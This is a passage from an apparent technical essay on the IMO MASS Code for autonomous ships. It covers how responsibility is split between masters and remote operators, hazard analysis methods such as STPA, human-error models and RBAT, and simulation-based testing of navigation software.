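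Respondents to the Norwegian survey typically asked questions such as "Who will do all the maintenance?" Others asked how the ship would handle a total loss of power and who would evacuate the passengers. The evacuation question is urgent in Norway, where the Public Roads Administration requires new ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing to run with minimal human intervention from autumn 2026. The MASS Code doesn't resolve it because the code doesn't cover passenger ships.

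Under Chapter 15 of the Code, qualified people should be available "on board or remotely" to monitor, diagnose and correct faults. A remote team can fix a frozen computer, but the Mayflower's team could not replace a broken exhaust coupling in mid-Atlantic, even though it had diagnosed the fault from shore. The seafarers' concern about repairs is therefore well founded for long voyages with nobody aboard, but weaker for a ferry that reaches a quay every half hour. Ferries add a new source of faults, however. Operators told Man and Persson that their automatic charging equipment repeatedly failed to connect or disconnect properly.

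Seafarers also want enough people aboard for emergencies, and some warned companies against using automation as an excuse to cut safety staffing. The business case for remote operation depends largely on such cuts. One operator of a remote centre said crews made up 50% to 60% of operating costs on short routes. The operator complained that rules requiring a crew on board undermined the main economic reason for the centre.

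Cyberattacks could also cause faults that are hard to repair from a distance. In interviews for *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (2025), six mariners expected autonomous and remotely operated ships to increase this risk, and one said that "everything has to be connected". Eleven participants worried about outside contractors who come aboard in port. A ship without an engineer would probably need more of these visits and have fewer people aboard to supervise them.

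### One master at a time

None of the 12 Norwegian topics is about who gets the blame when the software makes a mistake. Interviewees in the ferry study had a related fear, that unclear authority could make people hesitate or act against each other, or could leave nobody accountable. As a remedy, some navigators wanted the crew on board to keep control of manoeuvring for now, while some fleet engineers ashore wanted the centre to be in charge from the start and hand control to the ship only when necessary.

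Under the IMO's MASS Code, the master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation when software is navigating. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. The master should be on the ship whenever there are any "crew or persons on board", even a single technician.

However, the person responsible for a ship doesn't have to be the one at the controls. The Code allows a centre to operate functions of a ship that still has people aboard. The master on the ship is then responsible for a turn that a remote operator ordered or the software initiated. Under the Code, the master should have the means to intervene, and in an emergency should be able to take control until the emergency ends.

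### Responsibility without direct control

Masters have always been responsible for things they don't do themselves, such as the steering of the ship by a junior officer while the captain sleeps. Having a single responsible person also prevents the company, the centre and the software supplier from blaming each other after an accident. The Code also preserves the master's overriding authority on safety. In the CHIRP case where managers extended an uncrewed vessel's mission despite the marine team's concerns, a master with that authority could have called the vessel back.

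But a captain has sailed with the junior officer and can ask questions, give standing orders, and stay on the bridge if the officer seems unsure. A captain usually can't assess the software in this way or change how it works. Being able to intervene is also little use without the time to do it. In the Storfjord experiment, officers with one or two minutes to decide did not intervene in some dangerous manoeuvres. If an error raises no alarm, as in the divers' flag example, the captain may have no reason to intervene.

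In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in the Code, which defines autonomous systems as working without human intervention but also requires human oversight. She therefore doubts that any function can be completely autonomous in practice. Her analysis relies on a late draft, and the definition in the adopted text is narrower, covering systems that determine their actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A system can meet that definition while someone stands ready to override it, so the contradiction is smaller than she suggests. Her doubt still applies to responsibility, because a person who can override a system does not necessarily control it.

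It seems fair to hold masters responsible for decisions they had the time, information and authority to make, such as sailing with a known fault or ignoring an alarm, but not for errors that the software gave them no chance to notice. Investigators can separate these cases only if they know what the master could see. The Code helps by calling for ships to log their automated decisions and keep the data for at least 30 days. It also calls for mechanisms to hold those who develop, deploy or operate the software accountable, but its software chapter does not explain how to divide the blame between them and the master.

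### The seafarers' proposal and the adopted text

Three seafarers' organisations joined Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom in proposing a new text for the chapter of these rules on the human element. The organisations were the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. The Council of the EU's *Development of a Goal-Based Instrument for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025) contains a March 2025 draft of the proposal.

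The sponsors wanted to narrow the chapter to manning and training. IMO had already agreed to move the provisions on designing systems for people to another chapter, and to leave remote operators' labour and social conditions to the International Labour Organization. The adopted chapter 14 follows much of the proposal, including the rules that a ship has one master at a time and that the master must be on board if anyone else is. The table shows where the proposal and the adopted chapter differ.

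| Subject | Draft proposal, March 2025 | Chapter 14 as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Several masters on one voyage | Allowed if the flag state approves the manning levels | Allowed, without this condition |
| Before taking command or a watch | Time to become familiar with the ship and the centre | Also time to establish situational awareness |
| Poor data links | Taken into account when setting crew numbers | Only a general provision on system failures |
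| Demands on remote operators | Not too many systems and displays | Duties that maintain attentiveness |
| Experience in a remote centre | No provision on renewing certificates | May count as sea service for renewing certificates |

The adopted text is better than the proposal on taking command, because a master can know a ship well without knowing what is happening around it. It is weaker on data links, because the proposal would have made companies plan explicitly for the extra operators a centre may need when connections are poor.

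Counting remote experience toward certificate renewal makes a career ashore easier, since operators don't have to return to sea. But it also lets someone stay formally qualified for years without feeling a ship move or steering one by hand, which worries many seafarers.

The sponsors also asked whether one master could be responsible for several ships. An IMO working group had supported the idea in principle, but nobody had worked out the conditions. The sponsors wanted to postpone the question until after the voluntary Code, when there would be some experience to draw on. Chapter 14 limits each ship to one master at a time but doesn't state how many ships a master may have. In practice, the rule on masters being aboard would restrict shared masters to ships with nobody on them.

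### What a remote operator has to know

Remote operators need the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires, as well as training in remote operation and an assessment of what they have learned. They must also get to know each ship and centre where they work. Crews and operators who work together should hold joint drills for emergencies and system failures.

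The Code sets no syllabus or minimum hours for the extra training. Kuntasa and Lirn developed a model of the skills a remote operator needs because STCW standards had not been adapted to the job. Experts in the ferry study named the lack of specific training standards and certificates as a major barrier. Interviewees thought operators would need to understand electrical and digital systems, diagnose faults from a distance and divide their attention among several vessels. Captains learn little of that last skill on conventional ships, so even an excellent one may need a lot of practice before supervising three ships at once.

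A binding version of the Code is planned for 2032, according to *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026) by IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers. Until then, each flag state has to judge whether an operator's extra training is good enough, and two operators doing the same job under different flags may have learned quite different things.

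## Analysing the hazards of a handover before the ship sails

Before a flag state approves an autonomous ship, the company seeking approval has to assess what could go wrong on the ship and in its remote operations centre. Under Chapter 7 of the MASS Code, adopted by IMO, the ship should be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be. The company can choose its method, and a footnote refers to several. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Another is RBAT, a risk-assessment tool that the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned for autonomous ships.

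### When every part works

Engineers traditionally analyse hazards by studying how components fail. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. In a fault tree, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods suit pumps and generators, which wear out in known ways and have failure statistics.

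Suppose a handover needs an alarm, a data link and a workstation, and each fails once in 10,000 calls. The chance that at least one fails is about 3 in 10,000. In the earlier example of a centre with ten ships, a second ship called during about 6% of interventions. Two calls at once are therefore about 200 times as likely as a broken part, but a hazard analysis that only lists parts would leave them out.

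The crew of the survey ship Manawanui tried to steer while the autopilot was still engaged. The Code uses the term "systemic failures" for failures that arise from the structure of a system, including unforeseen interactions between its elements. The risk assessment should cover these as well as random failures, such as a worn-out part, and systematic failures, which result from inadequate work processes.

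### An STPA of one request

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA, and the Code refers to the handbook she wrote with John Thomas. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. The analyst uses the diagram to work out which control actions could be unsafe, and then what could cause them.

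The container ship in the earlier head-on example has nobody aboard, and its remote operator also watches two other ships. The loss to prevent is a collision. The hazard is that the ship comes within one nautical mile of a ship ahead while neither the software nor the operator is carrying out a manoeuvre that will keep the two ships apart. Each row of the table describes one arrow in the diagram of the control loop.

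| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation system | Ship | Rudder and engine commands |
| Ship | Navigation system | Position, speed, radar echoes, camera images |
| Navigation system | Operator | Request to take control, reason, time left |
| Operator | Navigation system | Acknowledgement, takeover, override |
| Operator | Ship | Rudder and engine commands after the takeover |
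| Ship | Operator | Camera and radar pictures, actual heading and speed |

Each controller acts on a model of the situation. The operator's model is what they believe, for example that the software is still steering. The software's model consists of stored values, such as "operator available: yes". When one of these models no longer matches reality, an unsafe action often follows, even when the equipment works.

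*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* applies a security version of STPA to a ship's ballast controls and gives four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies these to the action "request a person to take control".

| How the request is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner has no safe course, but the system sends no request |
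| Given when harmful | The request arrives during a correct avoidance turn, and the operator interrupts the turn |
| Too late or in the wrong order | Too little time remains, or the software releases the rudder before the operator has taken control |
| Withdrawn too soon | A gap between fishing boats opens briefly, the alert clears and the operator turns to another ship, then the gap closes |

The example of the withdrawn request involves no fault. The alert clears because its condition has cleared, which is how many alarms work. The low-oil alarms on the cruise ship Viking Sky also cleared this way in the hours before the ship lost power.

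### From a late request to a testable requirement

A late request can have several causes, and one is a specification that gives a distance where it should give a time. Suppose the designers set the system to call the operator when the other ship is three miles away. In the head-on example, that left the operator four minutes. If the other ship is a fast ferry doing 25 knots instead of 15, the operator has only three, even though the software works exactly as specified.

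The workstation could be another cause, because it might record the operator as available whenever they are logged in, even if they are dealing with a different ship. In the earlier example, an operator doing so needed 4 minutes 10 seconds. The tracking software might also wait for several consistent radar echoes before reporting a new ship, which prevents false alarms but leaves the operator less time.

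From these causes the analyst could derive a requirement like this one:

- The system shall send the request at least five minutes before the last point at which a turn still works if the operator has another ship's display open, and at least two and a half minutes before it otherwise.
- If less time than that remains when the system detects the problem, the ship shall start its fallback manoeuvre without waiting for an answer.

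Five minutes' warning means sending the request at 3.5 miles if the closing speed is 30 knots, and at 4.3 miles if it is 40 knots. A tester can simulate encounters at different speeds, open another ship's display and compare the times in the log. A tester can't check a requirement such as "the operator shall have ample time" in this way.

The five minutes allowed for a takeover still have to be based on measurements of real operators, because otherwise the software could pass the test with a time too short for people. Christensen and colleagues cite initial experiments on highly automated inland vessels suggesting that a takeover can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A design that allows only 20 seconds at sea should therefore fail the review.

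Earlier requests are also more often unnecessary, so the analyst has to return to the table and check whether the requirement meant to prevent late requests has made harmful requests more likely.

### What published STPA studies add

Researchers have used STPA on autonomous ships for several years, and one of its advantages seems to be that it covers the link to shore. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites reviews of earlier risk studies. One found that STPA was the only method researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between the ship and the remote operations centre. Another found only two studies that dealt with this communication, one using STPA and the other using brainstorming and a Bayesian network. STPA may cover the link because its diagrams have to show what passes between controllers, whereas someone working through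 a list of parts can treat the link as another part that either works or doesn't.

A synthesis of 100 studies on the transparency of ship automation found that unsafe control actions by people are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This supports analysing the request to take control separately and in detail. The finding doesn't show how often such actions occur, because an STPA only identifies which ones are possible.

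An STPA can identify dozens of unsafe actions, each with several causes, and without numbers it is harder for the company to decide which to deal with first. The result also depends on the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the VHF radio, for example, the analysis will not include the case where the operator is talking to a pilot when the handover request arrives.

### Estimating the chance of human error

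Probabilistic methods are meant to supply the missing numbers. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is one of the oldest. *A new hybrid approach to human error probability quantification* traces it to Swain and Guttmann in 1983. The analyst divides a task into steps, gives each step a probability of error, adjusts that probability for conditions such as stress, and combines the steps in an event tree. At each branch of the tree, the operator either succeeds or fails.

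Suppose an operator misses 2% of handover requests, misjudges the situation in 5% of those they notice, and enters the wrong command in 1% of the rest. The handover then succeeds about 92% of the time (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99) and fails about 8% of the time.

In *Prediction Model of Human Error Probability in Autonomous Cargo Ships*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) combined THERP with a Bayesian network to study emergencies on remotely controlled ships. They first analysed what staff in a shore control centre would do in an emergency and built an event tree of the possible errors. They then built a network for the perception, decision and execution stages. A Bayesian network links each event to the conditions that influence it, so it can represent how a single condition, such as fatigue, raises the chance of error at several stages.

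The following example shows how this works. It assumes that the operator is busy with another ship during 10% of requests. A free operator misses 1% of requests and misjudges 4% of situations, while a busy one misses 10% and misjudges 20%. Both enter the wrong command 1% of the time. The chance of failure is then 5.9% with a free operator and 28.7% with a busy one. The overall figure is

0.9 × 5.9% + 0.1 × 28.7% ≈ 8.2%.

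The network can also work backwards from a result to its likely causes. The operator was busy in 10% of all handovers but in about 35% of the failed ones (2.87 / 8.2). An accident investigator could use this to decide what to check first.

### How much depends on the experts

Zhang and colleagues took their probabilities from experts. Few people can sensibly say whether an operator errs 3% or 7% of the time, so the researchers used fuzzy theory to convert verbal judgements into numbers. An analyst might define "low" as a range from 0% to 15% with a peak at 6%, then average those three values to get 7%. With a range from 0% to 7% and a peak at 2%, "low" would become 3%.

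Such differences have a large effect on the result. The table repeats the example with the guesses of three imaginary experts.

| Assumption | Optimist | Middle | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator is busy | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Misjudgement when free | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Misjudgement when busy | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Handovers that fail** | **3.8%** | **8.2%** | **18%** |

The chances of missing a request or entering a wrong command are the same in all three columns. None of the guesses is absurd, but the pessimist's result is almost five times the optimist's. If a flag state allowed at most 5% of handovers to fail, whether the ship passed would depend on which expert the company had asked.

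Comparisons between safety measures are more reliable than the failure probabilities themselves. In the middle column, halving the time the operator is busy reduces failures from 8.2% to 7.1%, while a display that halves misjudgements reduces them to 5.5%. With the pessimist's figures, the same measures reduce failures from 18% to 12% and 11.4% respectively. The display reduces failures more in both cases, although only slightly more in the second. Zhang and colleagues likewise used a sensitivity analysis to find which factors matter most, which is a safer use of their model than quoting its probabilities.

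Other studies are also short of data. *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions* combines a fault tree with a fuzzy Bayesian network and names the lack of historical failure data as one of the two main obstacles. *Quantitative Processing of Situation Awareness for Autonomous Ships Navigation* models how an operator could lose situational awareness and describes its data as greatly limited. In *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, poor coordination between people and computers at the decision stage was pivotal. The study's recommendation of clearer displays agrees with the simulator experiments, but its model relies partly on experts' opinions about errors.

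Experiments can replace some of the guesses. Researchers built one Bayesian network with data from a virtual experiment based on the research ferry milliAmpere2, and found that the time available had the greatest effect on how well operators took over. The simple event tree above doesn't include time, so an operator who does everything correctly in five minutes counts as a success even if the ships met after four.

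### Risk models that run during the voyage

An analysis made before the ship sails has to use averages, such as the operator being busy 10% of the time. An online risk model recalculates the risk during the voyage from current data on traffic, visibility, equipment and the operator's workload. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Ingrid Utne and colleagues, 2020) proposed developing such a model from an STPA and expressing it as a Bayesian network. The ship's control system could use the calculated risk in its decisions.

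Suppose the model estimates the probability that the ship will need a person in the next half hour and the probability that the handover would fail. The second probability comes from the middle column of the earlier example, and the other values are assumptions. The ship slows down if the product of the two exceeds 0.1% and calls another operator if it exceeds 1%.

| Situation | Needs a person | Handover fails | Product | Response |
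|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, light traffic, operator free | 0.1% | 6% | 0.006% | Continue |
| Fog, six ships nearby, operator free | 5% | 6% | 0.3% | Slow down |
| Fog, six ships nearby, operator busy | 5% | 29% | 1.4% | Call another operator |

Conditions around the ship are the same in the second and third rows, but the risk is almost five times as high in the third because another ship needs the operator. A written limit on visibility or traffic would not account for this increase. The model also calls a person while the software can still cope, which leaves time to study the traffic before anything goes wrong.

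The calculation can still be wrong, because the probabilities come mostly from experts and the traffic data comes from the same sensors that may have missed a boat. If the result moved back and forth across a threshold, the ship would keep changing speed, and other crews would find it harder to predict. Designers could prevent this by setting a lower threshold for returning to normal speed, as with the wind alarm described earlier.

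### RBAT and its layers

RBAT avoids most of these estimates by counting safeguards. The classification society DNV developed it for EMSA between August 2020 and December 2024 to help EU governments analyse and approve early designs for autonomous ships. In 2023, a draft of the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* of IMO's safety committee proposed RBAT as a possible part of the future Code. The adopted Code mentions it only in the footnote.

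*The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into 19 steps. The analyst describes the voyage and the person or software responsible for each control action, then uses guidewords similar to STPA's, such as "not provided" and "stops too soon", to help find unsafe conditions. RBAT adds "not followed/rejected", which would apply when the ship does not carry out an operator's command because the autopilot is engaged. Eight guidewords and six types of cause give 48 combinations for each function, so analysts may merge or skip those that lead to the same outcome or have no effect on safety.

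The analyst rates each remaining scenario on three scales:

- **Severity** is the worst credible outcome if nothing stops the scenario, after allowing for restrictions such as a speed limit.
- **Exposure** is how often the ship meets the conditions that an accident requires, such as shallow water. It is high if they are present for more than 10% of the operating time in that phase of the voyage, and low if they are present for less than 1%.
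- **Mitigation effectiveness** depends mainly on the number of independent safeguards.

RBAT does not estimate how often the software will fail. Programming errors and unforeseen interactions stay hidden until particular circumstances occur, so failure statistics are of little use in assessing them. *RBAT Part 3 Final Report* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024) lists the absence of probability estimates among the method's strengths.

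The effectiveness scale starts at "low" for a system that can't handle its own faults. Built-in fault handling raises this to "moderate". Each independent layer normally adds one more level, so one layer gives "medium", two give "high", three give "very high" and four give "extremely high". A layer counts only if it would prevent the accident "regardless of what caused the unsafe condition".

Two identical control computers protect against a hardware failure, but under the rules on independence the second does not count as a separate layer against software errors, because both will react in the same way to an unexpected input. Even two satellite receivers of different designs may fail in the same way, because they meet similar requirements. Comparing satellite positions with those from an inertial system, which calculates position from the ship's measured movements, gives better protection.

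In a worked example, a ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. Kvinnesland and colleagues propose three layers of protection. First, the navigation system could steer clear or hold position, using a separate system that detects the danger of grounding. Second, the remote operator could notice the danger on the camera or radar picture and intervene. Third, the electronic chart could raise an alarm, after which the operator would act or, failing that, the ship would hold position by itself. They count only two layers, because the first and third might fail for the same reason. They rate the effectiveness "high" and the remaining risk "medium". The ship's joystick and emergency shutdown add nothing here, since nobody would use them without first detecting the problem.

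### The operator as a safeguard

RBAT distinguishes between active supervision, in which a person continuously watches a function, and passive supervision, in which the person only responds to alerts. These roles are much like those of the backup and passive operators described earlier. In many scenarios, effectiveness is one level lower with passive supervision.

An operator can count towards several layers if each layer detects the problem in a different way. This rule seems too generous, because an operator who has fallen asleep or misunderstood the situation may fail in every layer that needs their decision, however many alarms there are. Kvinnesland and colleagues do require analysts to check whether the operator can notice the problem, understand it, choose an action and carry it out, and they recommend a human reliability analysis if this is uncertain. For a handover, it would still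 be safer to count each person only once.

A count of layers also doesn't show differences in their quality. Suppose two layers each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If a shared cause, such as a blinded camera, also disables both in 5% of cases, both fail about 6% of the time. RBAT does not count a layer known to share a cause of failure with another, but analysts can miss shared causes.

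The method doesn't directly handle several ships per operator either. The analyst has to check separately whether each layer would still work if another ship needed the operator's full attention. In one of RBAT's examples, one operator is responsible for two ships that both need active supervision as they enter port. If they arrive together, the layers that depend on the operator may no longer count. Under chapter 6 of the Code, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

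### Conditions no analyst imagined

The earlier example, in which the camera system misses a divers' flag while every measurement is within its limits, is a useful test of all these methods.

| Method | What it would reveal about the flag |
|---|---|
| Component analysis | Nothing, because no part fails |
| STPA | That the system might misread an object and send no request, even if nobody thinks of divers |
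| Event tree or Bayesian network | The effect on risk, if someone adds the error and guesses how often it occurs |
| Online risk model | Nothing during the voyage, because all its inputs look normal |
| RBAT | How few layers would detect the error, if someone enters the case |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works best here because the analyst can start from the unsafe action without knowing what will cause it. However, a resulting requirement such as "request a person whenever the camera system misreads a scene" is difficult to test, because it can't be checked against every possible scene and the system may have no indication that it has misread one.

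RBAT would give a more useful warning. Its list of hazardous conditions includes swimmers and surfers, though not divers, so an analyst might well think of a similar case. The built-in checks wouldn't react, because the software is tracking the boat correctly, and a separate collision-avoidance system would measure a normal passing distance. Only an operator watching the camera feed could recognise the flag, so the effectiveness would be "moderate" with active supervision and "low" with passive supervision. A company planning to have one passive operator for ten ships would have to explain what else protects the divers.

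RBAT's treatment of small craft shows why analysts should look beyond the most dramatic accident. A five-knot speed limit can make a collision with another ship survivable, but a kayaker could still die at that speed. The kayak may also not appear on radar, which removes a layer of protection. The remaining risk can therefore be higher for the kayak, although the ship meets fewer kayaks than other ships.

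The Code asks only for safeguards against single failures and "foreseeable events" that affect several systems at once. A company could comply and still overlook a hazard that its analysts had never encountered. Including fishermen, pilots and harbour staff in the analysis would help, because they have seen things on the water that software engineers have not. The company should also repeat the analysis after every near miss that doesn't match a scenario on its list. The Code calls for repeating the affected part of the analysis when a change in the original assumptions, systems or equipment alters how the ship operates, but its chapter on risk assessment doesn't mention near misses.

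## Testing and approving a ship for conditions nobody listed

A hazard analysis covers only the situations its analysts think of. Tests can reveal others, because a ship at sea or in a simulator sometimes meets a combination of events that nobody planned. The company and the flag state then have to judge how much testing is enough, and for rare failures they need far more than a normal sea trial can provide.

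### What sea trials can show

Suppose a company wants to show that its navigation system fails less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To claim the target with 95% confidence, the company needs a trial so long that a system failing once in 10,000 hours would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure. This gives

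*T* = −ln(0.05)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ* = 30,000 hours,

or 3.4 years of sailing day and night. If the system fails once along the way, the company needs about 47,000 hours to make the same claim.

The target isn't strict either. A ship that sails 5,000 hours a year would still have a failure about every two years, and a fleet of 20 would have about ten a year. To show a rate a hundred times lower, a single ship would have to sail for more than 340 years.

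The calculation also assumes that conditions in the trial are like those in service. Yara Birkeland's trip takes about an hour, so 30,000 hours would mean 30,000 trips over the same 11 miles, which would reveal little about another coast. Even a trial on the coast where the ship will work includes little time in the conditions that matter most. If a ship spends one hour in 500 in dense fog among fishing boats, 30,000 hours include only 60 hours of it. If nothing goes wrong in those 60 hours, the company can claim only that the system fails less than once in 20 hours of those conditions.

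Software updates weaken the evidence further because, strictly speaking, hours at sea count only for the software version in use at the time. A ship that sails 5,000 hours a year and gets an update every three months collects 1,250 hours per version, enough to show a failure rate below about one in 420 hours. Engineers can reasonably argue that a small correction to a display leaves the older evidence intact. That argument is much weaker if they have retrained an image-recognition network, because retraining can change how it responds to any image.

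The same arithmetic applies to simulated encounters. In *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021), a learned collision-avoidance system behaved correctly in all 100 runs each of head-on encounters, crossings from starboard and crossings from port. A perfect score in 100 runs shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%. At that rate, a ship with ten such encounters a day could fail every three or four days. The researchers also said there was no guarantee that the system would do as well in more complex traffic.

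### Sampling encounters in a simulator

Real-life tests alone aren't enough for companies to introduce autonomous navigation systems safely, according to *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, which describes a prototype test system. DNV takes the same view in *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* and has set out to build an automatic simulation tool for its own approval work. DNV has a vested interest in such tools, but the arithmetic above supports its view.

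The prototype uses a digital twin of the ship, with mathematical models of its sensors, rudder and engines. A virtual world adds weather, geography and other traffic, and a test manager creates the encounters and scores the results. If 64 copies of such a simulator each ran ten times faster than real time, they would simulate 30,000 hours in about two days, and engineers could repeat all the tests after every update.

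Someone still has to choose which encounters to simulate. Four numbers can describe one approaching ship: its bearing, distance, course and speed. With ten values for each, there are 10,000 possible encounters. A simulator that takes one second per run would finish them in under three hours. With three approaching ships, there are a trillion possible encounters, which would take about 32,000 years.

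Engineers therefore test a sample. The method in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* draws traffic situations with Sobol sequences, which cover the possible values more evenly than random draws. It then uses fixed rules to pick out the hazardous situations. If the sample resembles real traffic, engineers can also use it to estimate how often the software fails. However, the sample will probably miss rare failures. If one encounter in a million ends in a collision, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none.

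### A search that tries to cause a collision

Adaptive stress testing uses a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, to search for failures in the software being tested. This program controls the software's surroundings. For example, it might change another ship's course or add an error to a measured position. It earns more reward the closer it comes to causing a collision and the more likely its changes are in real life. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of ordinary events lead to a collision.

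Likelihood matters because almost any ship will collide if someone steering another ship tries hard enough to hit it. Suppose a fishing boat can cause a collision either by making three ordinary course changes, each with a probability of 10%, or by making one wild turn with a probability of one in 100,000. The three ordinary changes have a combined probability of one in 1,000, so the search should report them first.

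Engineers developed the method for aircraft, where it helped certify a new collision-avoidance system. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel applied it to an earlier version of the navigation system of milliAmpere 2, a small passenger ferry. The ferry made about 400 crossings of a canal in Trondheim in 2022. Its planner keeps to a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed. The search program steered the other vessels and added noise to the positions the planner received.

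In Vatle and colleagues' simulated tests of a ferry's speed planner, most of the "failures" at first were other vessels ramming the ferry while it lay still, which no speed planner could prevent. They then counted a collision only if the ferry was moving, and reviewed the most likely collisions by hand. In thousands of runs, about 9% ended in a collision when the search had full access to the simulator, and about 8.1% when it could control only the simulator's random numbers. The small difference suggests that an outside tester can find almost as many failures without knowing the simulator's inner workings, which is useful for approval.

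The search was designed to cause collisions, so those percentages do not measure the ferry's accident rate. They also give little support to the researchers' conclusion that the results increase confidence in the ferry's behaviour, because a low percentage could mean either that the ferry avoids collisions well or that the search was ineffective.

### How far a search result can be trusted

More recent work shows how much the result depends on the search. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified collision-avoidance system against two ships controlled by a search program. Each ship could change course up to five times, by no more than 30 degrees, and the program lost reward for abrupt changes. A known weakness of the collision-avoidance system was that it dealt with threatening ships one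 at a time instead of together.

The search program trained for 10 million decisions over at least a million simulated encounters. It then caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic cases it had trained on. Across five separate trainings, each taking five to six days on 64 processor cores, the number of collision cases ranged from 64 to 69. The experiment shows that the method can exploit a weakness its developers already knew about, but not whether it would find an unknown one or how well it would do on new traffic cases.

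The researchers then changed the system so that it turned to port instead of starboard, and the score fell from 68 to 19. Most of this apparent improvement came from using an out-of-date search. After another 10 million decisions of training on both versions, the program caused collisions in 55 cases. A company should therefore retrain the search as well as rerun it after each software change. Otherwise, it might take a lower score as proof that its update had made the ship safer.

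The cases without a collision need the same caution. In one, two search methods found no collision, but a third caused one by sending a ship in at a wider angle and then turning it sharply. In two others, the approaching ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong paths to reach the ship being tested, so these cases did not really test its software. A result of no failures is meaningful only if the tester also reports how thorough the search was and whether a failure was possible.

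### Checking simulations against written rules

Engineers want to detect simulation runs in which the ship collided, came too close or broke a rule. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) proposes writing the requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time, so that a computer can check each run automatically.

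If a ship must always stay at least 500 metres from other vessels, one possible score for a test run is the smallest distance in metres minus 500. A closest approach of 620 metres scores +120, and one of 430 metres scores −70. Unlike a pass or fail, this score shows which runs only just passed.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the simulations run so far to estimate scores for encounters nobody has simulated yet, with a margin of uncertainty for each. Suppose the ship scored +250 when another vessel crossed at an angle of 40 degrees and +60 at 60 degrees. The model might predict a score near zero at 70 degrees and have a very wide margin at 120 degrees, so the search would try those two angles next. The search can stop when it finds a negative score, or when every predicted score minus its margin is above zero.

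The second way of stopping is reliable only if similar encounters get similar scores, and planners often violate this assumption. If the software passes ahead of the other vessel at 71 degrees and behind it at 72, it might fail to settle on either in a narrow band between those angles that the search never samples. The method also needs many more runs as the number of ships grows.

Turning the COLREGs into test criteria can itself introduce errors. The rules call for action in "ample time", and if an engineer sets this at too few minutes, a ship can pass every test run while acting later than a good officer would.

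*Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes two recent additions. Krasowski and colleagues used a simulator to check a navigation rule written in the same kind of logic while the ship was moving, allowing for errors in the ship model. Dietrich and colleagues tested a docking system on a scale model in a water basin. A basin is a sensible step between simulation and the sea because real water and thrusters can expose errors in the equations, but it can't reproduce a busy harbour.

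### Simulated sensors and simulated people

Simulators reproduce the motion of ships better than they reproduce what cameras and radar detect. Vatle and colleagues imitated sensor errors by adding smoothly varying noise to the other vessels' positions. This simulates small tracking errors, but not a camera missing a boat. Their ferry model also assumed a calm sea without wind.

Engineers can test a ship's image-recognition network on artificial camera images of fog, glare and small boats. But these images can differ from the photographs the network was trained on, so it may make mistakes on simulated waves that it wouldn't make at sea, or find simulated boats unusually easy to detect. Engineers can check for this by rebuilding a recorded voyage in the simulator and comparing the network's results on the real and artificial images. If it finds 90% of the buoys in the artificial images but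 only 70% in the real ones, the simulated test is too easy. They can't make this comparison for a scene that no camera has recorded, and the simulator will include an unusual object, such as a divers' flag, only if someone thought to add it.

Simulated people are harder to trust. The easiest way to simulate an operator is as a fixed delay, such as three minutes between the alarm and the command. With a time budget of five minutes, this operator would be on time in every run. But real response times vary. If half were longer than three minutes and one in 20 was longer than eight, about one in five would exceed the budget, assuming a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. A fixed delay also leaves out wrong diagnoses, such as the one that sank Manawanui.

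The crews of the other ships are simulated too. In the experiment by Sitorus and colleagues, the search rewarded them for steering towards the ship being tested, whereas real crews usually try to get out of the way. Real crews also make mistakes, such as turning the wrong way at the last moment, that a search program using smooth course changes might not imitate.

Testing the operators, at least, is practical. IMO's MASS Code calls for remote operators to take an active part in validating the system in "real-case scenarios" before it gets its certificates. If operators take control in time in 59 tests out of 59, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they fail less than 5% of the time. If they fail once, it needs 93 tests in total to make the same claim. At half an hour each, 59 tests take about 30 hours, which any company can manage. The company should use several operators, give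 them other ships to watch and not tell them when the alarm will come.

### A safety case for taking control in time

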